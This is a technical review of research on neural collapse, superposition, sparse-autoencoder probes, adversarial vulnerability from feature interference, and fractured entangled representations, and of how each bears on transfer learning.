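Long training normally produces tight classes. In 2020, Papyan, Han and Donoho described an effect they called neural collapse, in which the activations for each class gather around their average as training continues, and the averages spread out until they are equally far apart.

Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, argue that collapse makes transfer easier. They measure it by the class-distance normalized variance, or CDNV, which for two classes is

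(variance of class 1 + variance of class 2) / (2 × squared distance between the class averages)

where the variance is the average squared distance of a picture from its class average. A low value means tight, well-separated classes. When classes are tight, a single labelled picture shows roughly where its whole class lies, so a new task needs very few examples. Galanti and colleagues show both in theory and in experiments that collapse extends to new pictures and even to new classes, provided that the network has trained on many classes with many pictures each.

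The theory assumes that the old and new classes are random draws from the same pool. Hui and colleagues broke this assumption by dividing one old class into several new ones.

*How Classifier Features Transfer to Downstream* (Yoo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical analysis of a two-layer network after one step of training to tell two classes apart. Training adds a direction β to the network's features, which is roughly the difference between the two classes. If an unseen class has the average picture μ, the sign of β · μ shows which training class it resembles, and the size shows how strongly. The larger the size, the more tightly the unseen class clusters. Training moves two unseen classes apart if their signs differ and together if they match. If β · μ is zero, training contributes almost nothing, and the features are about as useful as random ones.

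Yoo and colleagues also tested larger networks on pictures of cars, birds and products. Unseen classes usually clustered better when the training classes came from the same domain, and adding training classes helped only when they were related. This may be why transfer to the car task was so poor in the ImageNet experiments. ImageNet has broad classes such as convertibles and minivans, so many of the specific models in the car task fall into the same class, and training pulls them together.

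### Collapse on old classes and on new ones

Li, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Improving Transfer Learning of Deep Models via Neural Collapse*, measured collapse separately on the original task and on the new one. Their measure for K classes is

NC₁ = (1/K) trace(Σ_W Σ_B⁺)

where Σ_W is the covariance of the activations around their class averages, Σ_B is the covariance of the averages themselves, and ⁺ marks the pseudo-inverse, which plays the role of division. A lower value means more collapse.

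They trained ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-100, using different amounts of data augmentation and adversarial training to vary how the classes clustered. Networks with more collapse on the new pictures transferred better to linear probes. The same held across a range of ImageNet networks and across the layers of a single network. Less collapse on the old pictures also went with better transfer, but only up to a point, because an untrained network's activations vary a great deal within each class without separating the classes.

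Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, compared the layers of a network trained on 100 ImageNet classes. Layers with more collapse tended to transfer worse (correlation −0.60) but detect unfamiliar pictures better (0.77). The second result appears to contradict Frosst and colleagues, who found that entangled classes made outliers easier to spot, but the two groups used different tests. Frosst and colleagues looked at neighbours in the hidden layers, while Harun and colleagues used the network's class scores. To get both benefits, Harun and colleagues propose a design that keeps pictures spread out in the main network, by rewarding distance between each one and its nearest neighbour, and adds a small network on top that collapses the classes. Probes for new tasks use only the main network, and the detector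 of unfamiliar pictures uses both parts.

The link between collapse on the new task and good transfer is partly true by definition, because tight, well-separated classes are easy to classify. It still has some practical value. With CLIP, Li and colleagues could predict test accuracy from NC₁ on the training pictures, but not from the probe's accuracy on those pictures. However, more collapse on the training pictures can also come with lower test accuracy. When they fine-tuned a whole ResNet-50 on photographs of pets, NC₁ on the training pictures fell from 1.49 to 0.12, but test accuracy also fell, from 90.9% to 86.3%. The network probably overfitted, collapsing the training pictures without learning to separate new ones.

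### Spread along the line between classes

A class can be spread out and still be easy to separate from another, as long as the spread doesn't point towards the other class. Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti (2026), in *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning*, base their account of transfer on this. Their main measure, directional CDNV, counts only the spread along the line that joins two class averages:

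(variance of class i along the line) / (squared distance between the averages)

The network with units s and 3c shows how much the choice of measure matters. The average square is at (1, 0) and the average heart at (−1, 0), so the line between them runs along unit 1. All the spread within each shape runs along unit 2.

| Measure | Shape classes | Colour classes |
|---|---|---|
| Soft nearest neighbor loss (lowest over all temperatures) | 1.10 | 0 |
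| Index of class separation | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| CDNV | 2.25 | 0.03 |
| NC₁ | 0 | 0 |
| Directional CDNV | 0 | 0 |

The shapes are badly entangled according to the first three measures, which count spread in every direction. The last two measures ignore spread that can't affect a linear boundary between the averages, and their scores are perfect for both tasks. A linear probe can indeed read both factors without error.

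Luthra and colleagues prove a bound on the error of a simple classifier that assigns each picture to the nearest class average. With two classes, a picture is misclassified only if it lies at least halfway towards the other average. If the averages are known exactly and V is the directional CDNV, the chance of this is at most 4V/(1 + 4V), however widely the class spreads in other directions. At V = 0.03, the error can't exceed 11%. With few labelled pictures, the estimated averages are inaccurate, and this inaccuracy depends on the total spread. Tight classes therefore still help when examples are scarce, as Galanti and colleagues argued, but the benefit shrinks as the number of examples grows.

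Luthra and colleagues trained four kinds of self-supervised network, which learn from unlabeled pictures. During training, directional CDNV fell from 0.5–2 to about 0.03–0.13, while ordinary CDNV fell only modestly. This means the classes tightened mainly in the directions that separate them.

The same geometry lets one representation serve many tasks. Suppose two tasks divide the same pictures independently, as shape and colour do. If squares and hearts each have little spread along the line between their averages, colour can't vary much along that line, so the line between the colour averages must point in a different direction. If each task has two equally common classes, the distance between class averages is the same in both tasks, and the directional CDNV is 0.01, then the cosine of the angle between the lines is at most 0.2, so they are at least 78 degrees apart. In an experiment with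 computer-drawn pictures that varied in colour, background, shape and size, the lines for different factors were considerably aligned before training and almost at right angles after it.

This could reconcile the findings. A task benefits when its own classes have little spread along the lines between them, but suffers when training for another task has removed the spread along those lines. Supervised training on one set of labels doesn't reward preserving spread in other directions, and objectives that produce tighter classes probably reduce that spread more. However, Luthra and colleagues didn't test this on the supervised networks that Kornblith and colleagues had trained. Their tests of pretrained networks also used pictures from a subset of ImageNet, so many of the networks had already been trained on the same kinds of picture, though without labels.

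### Lost features and mixed features

If training shrinks a direction far enough, no probe can recover the feature. In *These Are Not All the Features You Are Looking For*, Yang, Zhang and Bottou (2025) argue that this can happen even when the pretraining data include the new task.

Their example has two features, φ₁ and φ₂, and four kinds of picture. The positive pictures lie at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the negative ones at (0, 1) and (0, −1). Each of four tasks leaves out one of these points. A task without (−1, 0) is easy to solve with φ₁ alone, since the remaining positive pictures have φ₁ = 1 and the negative ones have φ₁ = 0. A task without (0, −1) is just as easy to solve with φ₂ alone.

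Now suppose a network trains on a mixture of all four tasks. No straight line separates all four points, so the best linear classifier misclassifies the rarest one and gets the other three right. This takes only one feature, and Yang and colleagues assume that training tends to keep no more features than it needs, so the network drops the other feature. If it keeps φ₁, a probe can't solve the task that omits (0, −1), even with more pretraining data. The negative examples in that task have φ₁ = 0, which lies between the positive ones at 1 and −1.

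If the network had instead mixed the two features, for example by computing φ₁ + φ₂ and φ₁ − φ₂, a linear probe could solve each of the four tasks. The two networks might do equally well on the mixture, and the difference would appear only on a new task.

Yang and colleagues looked for lost features in real networks by training several ResNet-50s on ImageNet from different random starting points and concatenating their representations. The table compares one network trained for 450,000 steps with five trained for 80,000 steps each. The new tasks are iNaturalist 2018 (a large set of plant and animal species) and CIFAR-100.

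| Linear probe on | ImageNet | iNaturalist 2018 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 78.4% | 33.7% | 71.0% |
| Five networks joined | 77.8% | 46.2% | 77.1% |

The joined networks were no better on ImageNet but much better on the new tasks, with slightly less total training. The five networks seem to have learned different features that were equally useful for ImageNet, so each lacked some that the others had. Size alone doesn't explain the gain. In an earlier experiment that Yang and colleagues report, four joined networks reached 46.6% on iNaturalist, while a single wider network with the same number of weights reached 37.3%.

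These results show that a linear probe couldn't get the extra information from one network, but they don't show that the network had lost it completely. The network might have held the features in a faint or nonlinear form that another network made readable. A probe on joined networks also has more units to work with. Training a flexible nonlinear probe on the single network, with plenty of labelled examples, would help to distinguish these possibilities.

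Yang and colleagues expect fine-tuning to have the same limitation because they assume it changes the weights only slightly, but that assumption doesn't always hold. The squared-error network of Kornblith and colleagues reached 15.3% accuracy on cars with a linear probe and 91.4% after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning could rebuild whatever the last layer had lost by using the earlier layers and the new labels.

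## Superposition: features that share directions

A network with too few dimensions to give each feature its own direction can drop the least useful features. It can also use superposition, keeping more features than it has dimensions by letting some of their directions overlap. A probe's accuracy on one feature then depends on which other features are present in the same input.

### More features than dimensions

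Elhage and colleagues model a layer as

h = Wf = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d

where f lists the values of d features, h lists the activations of m units, and each column w_i of the matrix W is the direction of one feature. In superposition, d is larger than m. When every direction has length 1, a readout along w_i gives

w_i · h = f_i + Σ_(j≠i) (w_i · w_j) f_j

and the sum on the right is the interference from the other features.

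Shi and colleagues count features as superposed only if their directions overlap and some decoder (any function that estimates f from h) can recover each feature to a chosen accuracy. If no decoder can, the network has lost the features.

Recovery is possible because most features are absent from most inputs, and absent features add no interference to a readout, no matter how many the layer can represent. Suppose a layer has 768 units and the feature directions are random. The interference is typically about 0.16 if 20 other features are present at strength 1, and about 0.51 if 200 are present.

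Superposition tends to make neurons polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated properties. A rotation can also make neurons polysemantic without superposition, as with the units s + c and s − c. Shi and colleagues describe another cause, in which two features happen to start training on the same unit and remain on it, even though the layer has room to separate them.

Polysemanticity and the number of features a network represents can move in opposite directions. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) estimated how many features small networks represent when trained with dropout, which randomly switches off units. Earlier work had found that dropout makes neurons more polysemantic, but in this study it cut the estimated number of features by up to half. Bereska and colleagues suggest that the networks had room for fewer features because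 they copied each one across several units, which preserved it when some units were switched off.

### Two features in one dimension

The smallest example has two features and a single unit that computes h = f₁ − f₂. Each feature is independently present (1) with probability p and absent (0) otherwise. One decoder uses ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

| f₁ | f₂ | h | ReLU(h), estimate of f₁ | ReLU(−h), estimate of f₂ |
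|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The decoder is wrong only in the last row, where the features cancel. This happens with probability p². The variance of each feature is p(1 − p), so the decoder's R² for either feature is

1 − p² / (p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p)

This is 0.89 if each feature is present 10% of the time and 0.99 if each is present 1% of the time.

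A linear regression can't do nearly as well. Its best estimate of f₁ is p + h/2. If p is 10%, this gives 0.6 when only f₁ is present and −0.4 when only f₂ is, while the correct values are 1 and 0. The two features contribute equally to the variance of h, so R² is exactly ½ for every value of p. Making the features rarer reduces the regression's error, but it reduces the variance of f₁ by the same proportion.

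So a linear probe can recover a feature poorly even though the next layer, which has a ReLU, can use it almost without error. Shi and colleagues conclude that a low linear-probe score does not necessarily mean that a feature is absent.

The limit of ½ applies to estimating a feature's value. A linear classifier has a threshold, which can do the same job as the ReLU. The rule "f₁ is present if h is above ½" fails only when both features are present.

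A linear classifier can fail on a superposed layer when a task involves both features. Suppose the new task is to detect whether at least one of them is present. With the original features, a linear classifier could check whether f₁ + f₂ is above ½. In the superposed layer, the answer is yes at h = 1 and h = −1 but usually no at h = 0, and no single threshold on h can separate these cases. One more layer could separate them by computing ReLU(h) + ReLU(−h). Fixed-feature transfer with a linear probe would therefore fail on a task that fine-tuning could learn.

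No decoder can recover some combinations of features. Shi and colleagues give the example of three features in a plane, with directions 120 degrees apart. A ReLU decoder perfectly recovers any one of them that is present alone. But if all three are present at the same strength, their directions cancel and h is zero, just as it is when none are present. A layer like this could work well on its original task but fail on a new one where all three features often occur together.

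The width that a larger layer needs depends much more on how many features are present at once than on how many there are in total. According to results that Shi and colleagues review, a single linear map that reads every feature to a fixed accuracy needs a width that grows nearly with the square of the number present, but only with the logarithm of the total. A decoder that searches for the sparsest explanation of h can work with a width roughly proportional to the number present. These results assume well-designed directions, so they aren't guaranteed to hold for a trained network.

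### When interference helps

The two-feature example treats interference as noise, but *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) shows that interference can be useful when features are correlated.

In the simplest case, two features always appear together and share one unit, h = 0.71f₁ + 0.71f₂. Multiplying h by 0.71 gives ½f₁ + ½f₂ as the readout for both. When both features are present, each readout is 1, half from the feature itself and half from interference by the other. Prieto and colleagues call this linear superposition because a linear decoder can recover the features.

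They looked for the same effect in text. They divided Wikipedia articles into chunks and recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each. Then they trained autoencoders to compress each list into far fewer units and rebuild it. Words with related meanings formed clusters in a layer of 200 units. The clusters were weaker with 800 units but reappeared when training included weight decay, the penalty on large weights.

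In a network with 1,000 units, the twelve months formed a circle. Seasonal words lined up with the months they tend to occur with, so "December" helped the network reconstruct "Christmas". A ReLU could still remove interference that didn't help.

Weight decay matters because sharing directions takes smaller weights. If the network gives every word a direction of length 1 and filters out the interference, the squared weights add up to about 10,000, the number of words. If it relies entirely on correlations, they add up to only the number of units.

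This helps linear probes as long as the correlations hold. If f₁ appears without f₂ in the simple example, both readouts are ½, and a probe can't distinguish which feature is present. Prieto and colleagues note that interference matches the signal less well when the correlations in new data differ from those in training. Interference that helped on the original task can therefore produce a false signal on a new one.

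### Probes on features with one meaning each

If overlapping features are hard to read, separating them before training a probe might help. A common tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that converts an activation vector into a longer list of numbers, most of them zero. It then rebuilds the vector from these numbers, using a learned direction for each. Ideally, each number tracks one feature.

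In *Beyond Interpretability*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested whether monosemantic features, which each have a single meaning, make better inputs for a linear probe. They trained ResNet-18 image networks without labels and compared three representations: the ordinary one, the output of a sparse autoencoder trained on it, and that of a network trained with non-negative activations. The non-negativity constraint leaves most units at zero and makes each unit respond mainly to one class.

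They then trained probes with some fraction of the labels replaced by random wrong ones. The table shows accuracy on correctly labelled test pictures.

| Data set | Wrong labels in training | Ordinary features | Sparse autoencoder | Non-negative training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100 | 0% | 66.8% | 66.2% | 66.7% |
| ImageNet-100 | 50% | 56.4% | 59.7% | 62.3% |
| ImageNet-100 | 90% | 34.4% | 45.9% | 48.1% |
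| CIFAR-100 | 0% | 54.5% | 54.4% | 52.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50% | 49.9% | 51.3% | 52.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 90% | 35.7% | 39.1% | 44.9% |

Monosemantic features gave no benefit when the labels were correct, but they raised accuracy on ImageNet-100 by 11.5 to 13.7 percentage points when 90% of the labels were wrong. A probe can still learn from such labels because the errors are spread evenly over the other 99 classes, which leaves the correct label about eleven times as common as any particular wrong one. The probe can succeed if it learns the overall pattern and doesn't fit the individual errors, so the experiment mainly tests resistance to overfitting. Monosemantic features also helped when Zhang and colleagues trained the probe on clean pictures and added noise to the test pictures.

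Fine-tuning gave similar results. Zhang and colleagues continued training an ordinary network on ImageNet-100, with and without a constraint that kept the last layer's activations non-negative. With 10% of the labelled pictures, the constraint lowered accuracy on the training pictures but raised it by 3.9 points on new ones. With wrong labels, it raised accuracy by up to 11.9 points. These tests reused the pictures from pretraining and added labels, so they measure learning from few or wrong labels more than transfer to a different kind of data.

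The group also adapted the idea to a language model, Llama-2-7B-Chat. They modified LoRA, the usual method for fine-tuning with less compute, which leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to each weight matrix. Their version adds ReLUs to the correction, so that many of its intermediate values are zero. After fine-tuning on film reviews, the model with the modified correction judged the reviews more accurately than the one with ordinary LoRA (94.8% against 92.8%) and produced less harmful text, with an average harm score of 3.5 against 7.9. After fine-tuning on general instructions, the two models had almost the same harm scores, 6.0 and 6.1. The group measured how sparse the correction was but did not test whether its features had single meanings.

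These gains are hard to attribute to less superposition. Non-negative training changes which features the network learns as well as how it arranges them. A sparse autoencoder applies a nonlinear filter and gives the probe a different set of inputs. Either method could limit overfitting simply because few inputs are active at a time.

Zhang and colleagues also compared superposed and monosemantic features in a toy model with 40 concepts and 20 dimensions. The superposed features did better with clean data because they covered more concepts, while the monosemantic features did better with noise. However, each concept was present 80% of the time, and superposition works best when features are rare.

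Their mathematical argument is weaker. The task is to say which of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, is larger. A monosemantic unit computes x₁, and a superposed one computes x₁ − x₂. They prove that the superposed unit separates the classes better with clean labels, but that the monosemantic one does so when 25% to 50% of the labels are wrong. Their measure of separation is

(distance between class averages) / (product of the two standard deviations)

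Halving every value of a unit doubles this score but doesn't change how well a classifier can do. The sign of x₁ − x₂ always shows whether x₁ or x₂ is larger. Randomly flipping fewer than half the labels doesn't change the best threshold, so a well-fitted probe would still do better on the superposed unit.

### A larger test on language models

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found no consistent benefit from using sparse-autoencoder features to probe language models. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page, and trained probes on activations from Gemma-2-9B. For each task, they picked the 16 or 128 sparse-autoencoder features whose average activations differed most between the two answers, then trained an L1-penalized linear classifier on those features.

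Kantamneni and colleagues compared sparse-autoencoder probes with five ordinary methods, including logistic regression and small neural networks. A probe can look good by chance if researchers try many and report the best test score. To avoid this, the team used separate validation data to pick the best method for each task, then tested whether adding sparse-autoencoder probes to the options improved the results.

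With plenty of balanced data, the engineer would have chosen a sparse-autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance would have fallen slightly. There was also no average benefit with as few as two training examples, or when one answer was much rarer than the other. Wrong labels would also make the validation data unreliable, so for that test the researchers compared one sparse-autoencoder probe directly with logistic regression. The sparse-autoencoder probe was no better, whatever the share of wrong labels.

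The probes often did worse on changed inputs as well. Even when features are separated, a probe can rely on irrelevant ones. In one task, a probe using eight features had to detect the phrase "living room" in sentences in a different language from the training sentences. One of the eight features seemed to respond to scientific equipment, and keeping only the feature for living rooms improved the score a little.

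These results don't directly contradict those of Zhang and colleagues, whose largest gains came on images from a hundred classes with 90% of the labels wrong. With two classes, flipping half the labels already removes all the information, so no comparable test exists. The baselines may also matter, because Kantamneni and colleagues tuned the penalties on theirs, and a well-chosen penalty can limit overfitting without changing the features.

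The results give less support to the idea that sparse probes need fewer examples when each feature has its own unit, which Lachapelle and colleagues found to be true in simulations. One possible reason is that the autoencoders recover the features imperfectly. Another is that many of the tasks depend on properties that don't correspond to a few features.

### Can interference cause adversarial examples?

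Overlapping features may also make a network easier to attack. Suppose 100 features each overlap a target feature by 0.1, and an attacker can change the feature values by a Euclidean distance of at most 1. The attacker can then raise all 100 features by 0.1. Each change adds only 0.01 to the target's readout, but together they add 1, as much as fully switching on the target. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel and typically shift the readout by about 0.1. This would explain why networks can tolerate heavy random noise but fail under much smaller adversarial changes.

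Elhage and colleagues found that vulnerability to adversarial examples more than tripled as superposition formed in their toy model. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) extended this experiment, using networks that compressed 100 features into 20 units and then reconstructed them. Making the features rarer increased the number of features per dimension, and vulnerability rose with it, apart from a dip where the features formed opposite pairs.

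Gorton and Lewis then reversed the experiment by training the same kind of network on adversarial examples. This reduced the number of features per dimension and cut the average overlap between features to about half that in ordinary networks. Many of these networks were more robust than expected from their lower superposition. Gorton and Lewis suspect that some arrangements of overlapping features are safer than others.

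For real networks, Gorton and Lewis used the ResNet-18 models that Salman and colleagues had trained on ImageNet at different robustness levels. Nobody knows the true features of these networks, so Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on their activations and measured the reconstruction error. More robust networks had lower error, which they take as a sign of less superposition. But activations that vary in fewer directions would also be easier to reconstruct, whether or not the features overlap.

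An iterative attack also increased the average number of active autoencoder features in the last block from 126 to 351, while a weaker, one-step attack hardly changed it. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they can't control superposition in real networks, so they can't say how much of the vulnerability it causes.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, predicted the attacks themselves. Their simplest network has to say which of k classes has the most evidence in its input, and it squeezes that evidence through m units. If the layer computes h = Ex and scores each class by w · h, the most effective small change to the input is proportional to

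Eᵀ(w_target − w_source)

where "source" is the correct class and "target" is the class the attacker wants. When class directions overlap, this change also alters the evidence for classes that have nothing to do with either. The attacks that a standard search method found matched the formula closely, with a cosine similarity of 0.92–0.97.

When the number of units equalled the number of classes, the network learned directions at right angles, and all 1,000 attacks failed. With only two units, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% with two classes to 11.1% with eight.

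The same account explains why an attack made for one network can fool another. When the inputs were uncorrelated, networks with different random starting points arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks on one also worked on another. Strong correlations in the inputs led the networks to nearly the same arrangement, and the figure rose to 98%.

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the output. They measured how each attack changed the scores of the eight classes that were neither source nor target, and compared these changes with the overlaps between class directions. The correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two units and 0.16 when it had ten. In models without the narrow layer, stronger weight decay reduced the number of directions in which the activations varied from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation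 from 0.14 to 0.79.

This shows that overlaps shape the attacks, but removing most of the overlap did little to stop them:

| Units before the output | Accuracy on normal pictures | With blur, weather and other corruptions | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 50.2% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 78.2% | 66.5% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 87.5% | 74.8% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 89.1% | 77.2% | 13.8% |

Stevinson and colleagues use these figures to argue that vulnerability isn't just a lack of capacity, since accuracy under attack didn't rise with the other two measures. The figures also show that these networks had some other weakness. It could be superposition in earlier layers, which the experiment didn't measure, or something unrelated to superposition. The researchers conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary.

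### Does adversarial training reduce superposition?

If interference were the main cause of vulnerability, adversarial training should reduce superposition everywhere. Bereska and colleagues found that it doesn't.

They estimated the number of features from the share p_i of total activity that each sparse-autoencoder feature accounts for:

F = exp(−Σ_i p_i log p_i)

Four equally active features give F = 4. If one accounts for 97% of the activity and the others for 1% each, F is only 1.2. Dividing F by the number of units gives their measure of superposition.

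The effect of adversarial training depended on the task and the size of the network. F rose by up to 100% on simple tasks with two classes, but fell by up to 60% with ten classes. Networks with only 8 hidden units lost features, while those with 512 gained them, even with ten classes. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, early layers lost features and later ones gained many. Bereska and colleagues suggest that networks with spare capacity add features as a defence, while those without it keep only the most useful ones.

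The conflict with Gorton and Lewis is partly due to measurement. F doesn't measure overlap directly, and a layer with spare room can gain features without making any of them overlap more. Both groups also use sparse autoencoders for real networks, and an autoencoder may split one feature into several. So it remains unclear whether robust networks generally have less superposition, and anyone who uses superposition to explain why they transfer as they do would have to show that they do have less.

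### The objection from narrow, deep networks

*Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) compares hundreds of adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 and reports that deep and narrow ones are more robust than shallow and wide ones that use the same amount of computation. *Robust Principles* (2023) likewise recommends networks that are narrower for their depth than the standard ResNet-50. These findings are the opposite of what one might expect if superposition causes vulnerability, since narrow layers have fewer dimensions and so might be expected to have more superposition.

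Defenders of the superposition account reply that a deep network can spread its features over more layers. If two networks have the same total number of neurons and learn the same features, there is no obvious reason for the narrower one to have more superposition. Critics answer that superposition depends on the width of each layer. If every layer has to pass on the same information about a picture, a narrow layer must pack it more densely.

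Neither argument settles the matter, because these studies of network shape didn't measure superposition. A narrow layer can also represent fewer features, as the smallest networks of Bereska and colleagues did after adversarial training. The effect of width also depends on the layer. *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* (2021) reports that narrowing either of the first two stages made networks less robust, while moderately narrowing the last stage could make them more robust. Narrower layers are therefore not always more vulnerable, but these results don't show whether interference causes vulnerability when the number of features stays the same.

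## Fractured entangled representations: same output, different internals

Entangled factors, entangled classes and superposition describe how a network arranges the activations in a layer, while entangled functions are about how the whole network computes its output. Kumar and colleagues argue that two networks can produce the same output for every possible input and still differ greatly in how well they could learn something new.

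Kumar and colleagues' fractured entangled representation hypothesis is that ordinary training tends to produce representations that are both fractured and entangled. A representation is fractured if the network computes one concept in several disconnected places, and entangled if functions that should be independent interfere with one another. Kumar and colleagues compare a fractured representation to software in which programmers have copied and pasted the same logic into many files. The ideal is a unified, factored representation, in which the network computes each concept once and keeps independent functions apart.

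A one-dimensional picture illustrates fracture. Suppose a network draws a strip that is dark in the middle and brightens equally towards both ends, so the brightness at position x is |x|. A unified network could do this with one unit that computes |x|. A fractured network could use two units, one that computes x on the right half and one that computes −x on the left half, each giving 0 elsewhere. If every output weight is 1, the two networks draw exactly the same strip, but they respond differently to changes:

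| Change | Unified network | Fractured network |
|---|---|---|
| Double one output weight | Both ends become twice as bright | Only one end becomes brighter |
| Fine-tune to draw 2\|x\|, using examples from the right half only | Correct on both halves | Correct on the right, unchanged on the left |
| Train a linear probe to tell left from right | Impossible | Easy |

The second row shows how fracture could harm transfer when examples are scarce. With examples from both halves, the fractured network would also learn the new strip. The third row shows that fracture can also help, because the two separate units keep a distinction that the unified unit loses.

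### Breeding a skull and training a copy

The main evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. It showed each visitor 15 pictures, each drawn by its own small network. The visitor chose one or more favourites, and the software produced the next generation by mutating and combining their networks. The networks started small and occasionally gained neurons or connections. Visitors could publish a picture for others to develop further. The site set no target, so the search was open-ended.

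Each network takes a pixel's horizontal and vertical coordinates, its distance from the centre and a constant, and outputs the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. Running the network on every pixel produces a picture that shows the network's entire behaviour. The units use various functions, including sines and bell curves. A bell curve of the horizontal coordinate has the same value at equal distances left and right of the centre, which makes it useful for producing symmetric pictures.

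Kumar and colleagues started with a network that had evolved to draw a skull, and compared it with a trained copy in four steps:

1. They rearranged the evolved network into ordinary layers without changing what it computed. Where a connection skipped layers, they added units that simply passed the value along.
2. They gave the same layered architecture random weights and trained it by gradient descent to match the colour of every pixel in a 256 × 256 picture of the skull. After 100,000 steps, its picture looked the same as the original.
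3. For each unit in both networks, they recorded the activation at every pixel and displayed the results as a picture.
4. They varied one weight at a time and redrew the output.

They did the same with a butterfly and an apple.

| | Evolved network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Units of the skull network | Symmetric from early on, with separate units for the outline, eyes, nose and mouth | An irregular patchwork that becomes symmetric only at the output |
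| Changing one weight, skull | Opens the mouth or makes the skull wink | Distorts the picture |
| Changing one weight, butterfly | Keeps the wings matched | Often breaks the symmetry |
| Changing one weight, apple | Can swing the stem without changing the rest | Changes the stem along with the size of the apple |

Kumar and colleagues tested whether the trained networks had a tidy representation that was merely rotated, like the units s + c and s − c. They rotated each layer of the trained skull network to line up with its main directions of variation, which made the pictures slightly more orderly but still far from those of the evolved network. They also changed groups of weights in random directions, a test that doesn't depend on how the layer is rotated. The evolved network again produced meaningful variations, while the trained one produced distortions. Networks that used only ReLUs were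 fractured too, so the unusual mix of activation functions isn't the cause.

These comparisons rely on people judging pictures, with no numerical measure of fracture. Kumar and colleagues chose the examples they printed, but they also published the full set of single-weight changes.

### From a skull to large models

The step from these pictures to worse learning in large models depends on several premises, only some of which Kumar and colleagues tested:

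1. *Networks with the same output can have very different internals.* The experiment shows this for three pictures.
2. *Training towards a fixed target tends to produce fractured, entangled internals.* They tested this only in small networks that each drew a single picture.
3. *The internals affect what small weight changes do.* The changes to single weights support this.
4. *If small weight changes preserve a network's regularities, it will learn new things more easily.* They didn't test this. It is plausible because learning consists of weight changes, but gradient descent doesn't change weights one at a time or at random. It adjusts all of them together to reduce the error, so it may avoid the distortions that appeared in the experiment.
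5. *Large models are fractured and entangled too.* The evidence is indirect.
6. *More data and larger models won't reliably fix the problem.* This is also untested.

If all six hold, large models should generalize poorly where training examples are scarce, because a rule learned in one context may not carry over to another. They should also struggle with continual learning, or learning a series of tasks without losing earlier skills. Kumar and colleagues describe a model with separate mechanisms for arithmetic in calculus and in physics. If it learned a better method for calculus, its physics would not improve.

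Entanglement could also cause forgetting, if learning one function damages another. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a network can lose a feature. New training can reduce the capacity allocated to the feature, or disrupt how later parts of the network read it. This disruption could happen when functions share weights, but that possibility doesn't show that fractured networks forget more.

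Kumar and colleagues give examples from language models for the fifth premise. GPT-3 correctly added up 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but always gave the wrong total for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. GPT-4 could add up both. In April 2025, GPT-4o could replace every other number in a list but failed to replace every other word in a sentence.

We would expect such failures if a model had separate mechanisms for the same operation, but they could have other causes. For example, replacing every other word in a sentence tends to make it ungrammatical, which conflicts with a language model's training. Kumar and colleagues count that conflict as entanglement, but the test doesn't measure anything inside the model.

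Studies of networks' internals provide better evidence. Kumar and colleagues cite an analysis of a network trained on Othello games, which found that the network tracks the board using many narrow rules. One rule applies only if a player has just moved to square A4 and squares B4 and C4 are occupied. Yet linear probes can read the board from such a network almost perfectly, so a high probe score doesn't show whether a network computes something in a unified way.

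### What else differed between the networks

Any of several differences in how the evolved and trained networks were produced could explain why their internals differ. People probably favoured symmetric pictures, and the skull's ancestors became symmetric long before any of them looked like a skull. Later generations inherited that symmetry. The evolved networks also grew gradually from simple beginnings, while the trained network started at full size and was trained directly to reproduce the finished picture.

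Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this and don't blame gradient descent alone. They cite a 2011 experiment in which Woolley and Stanley used the same evolutionary algorithm to reproduce Picbreeder images as fixed targets. The resulting networks had more neurons and connections than the originals, which suggests the fixed target matters more than the algorithm.

The choice of pictures also favours the evolved networks. Each target was the output of a network evolved through many rounds of human selection, so a compact solution was certain to exist. The trained network had only one skull to learn from, and nothing in its training showed that a mouth can open or an eye can close. A network trained on many different skulls might learn to control these parts separately. Kumar and colleagues suggested this experiment but didn't run it.

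*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) describes a new version of Picbreeder in which vision-language models replace the human visitors. The new version could help separate the effects of human taste from those of open-ended search, but it was designed to recreate the original site's conditions, not the quality of the representations.

### Follow-up experiments in 2026

In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested whether the evolved networks' wiring explains their organization. They kept the sparse wiring, replaced the weights with random values and retrained the networks. Some units became symmetric, but the effect was fragile and the networks never recovered the original organization. Kumar and colleagues had tried three times to train the skull network on its evolved wiring, before rearranging it into layers,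 but none of the attempts reproduced the picture.

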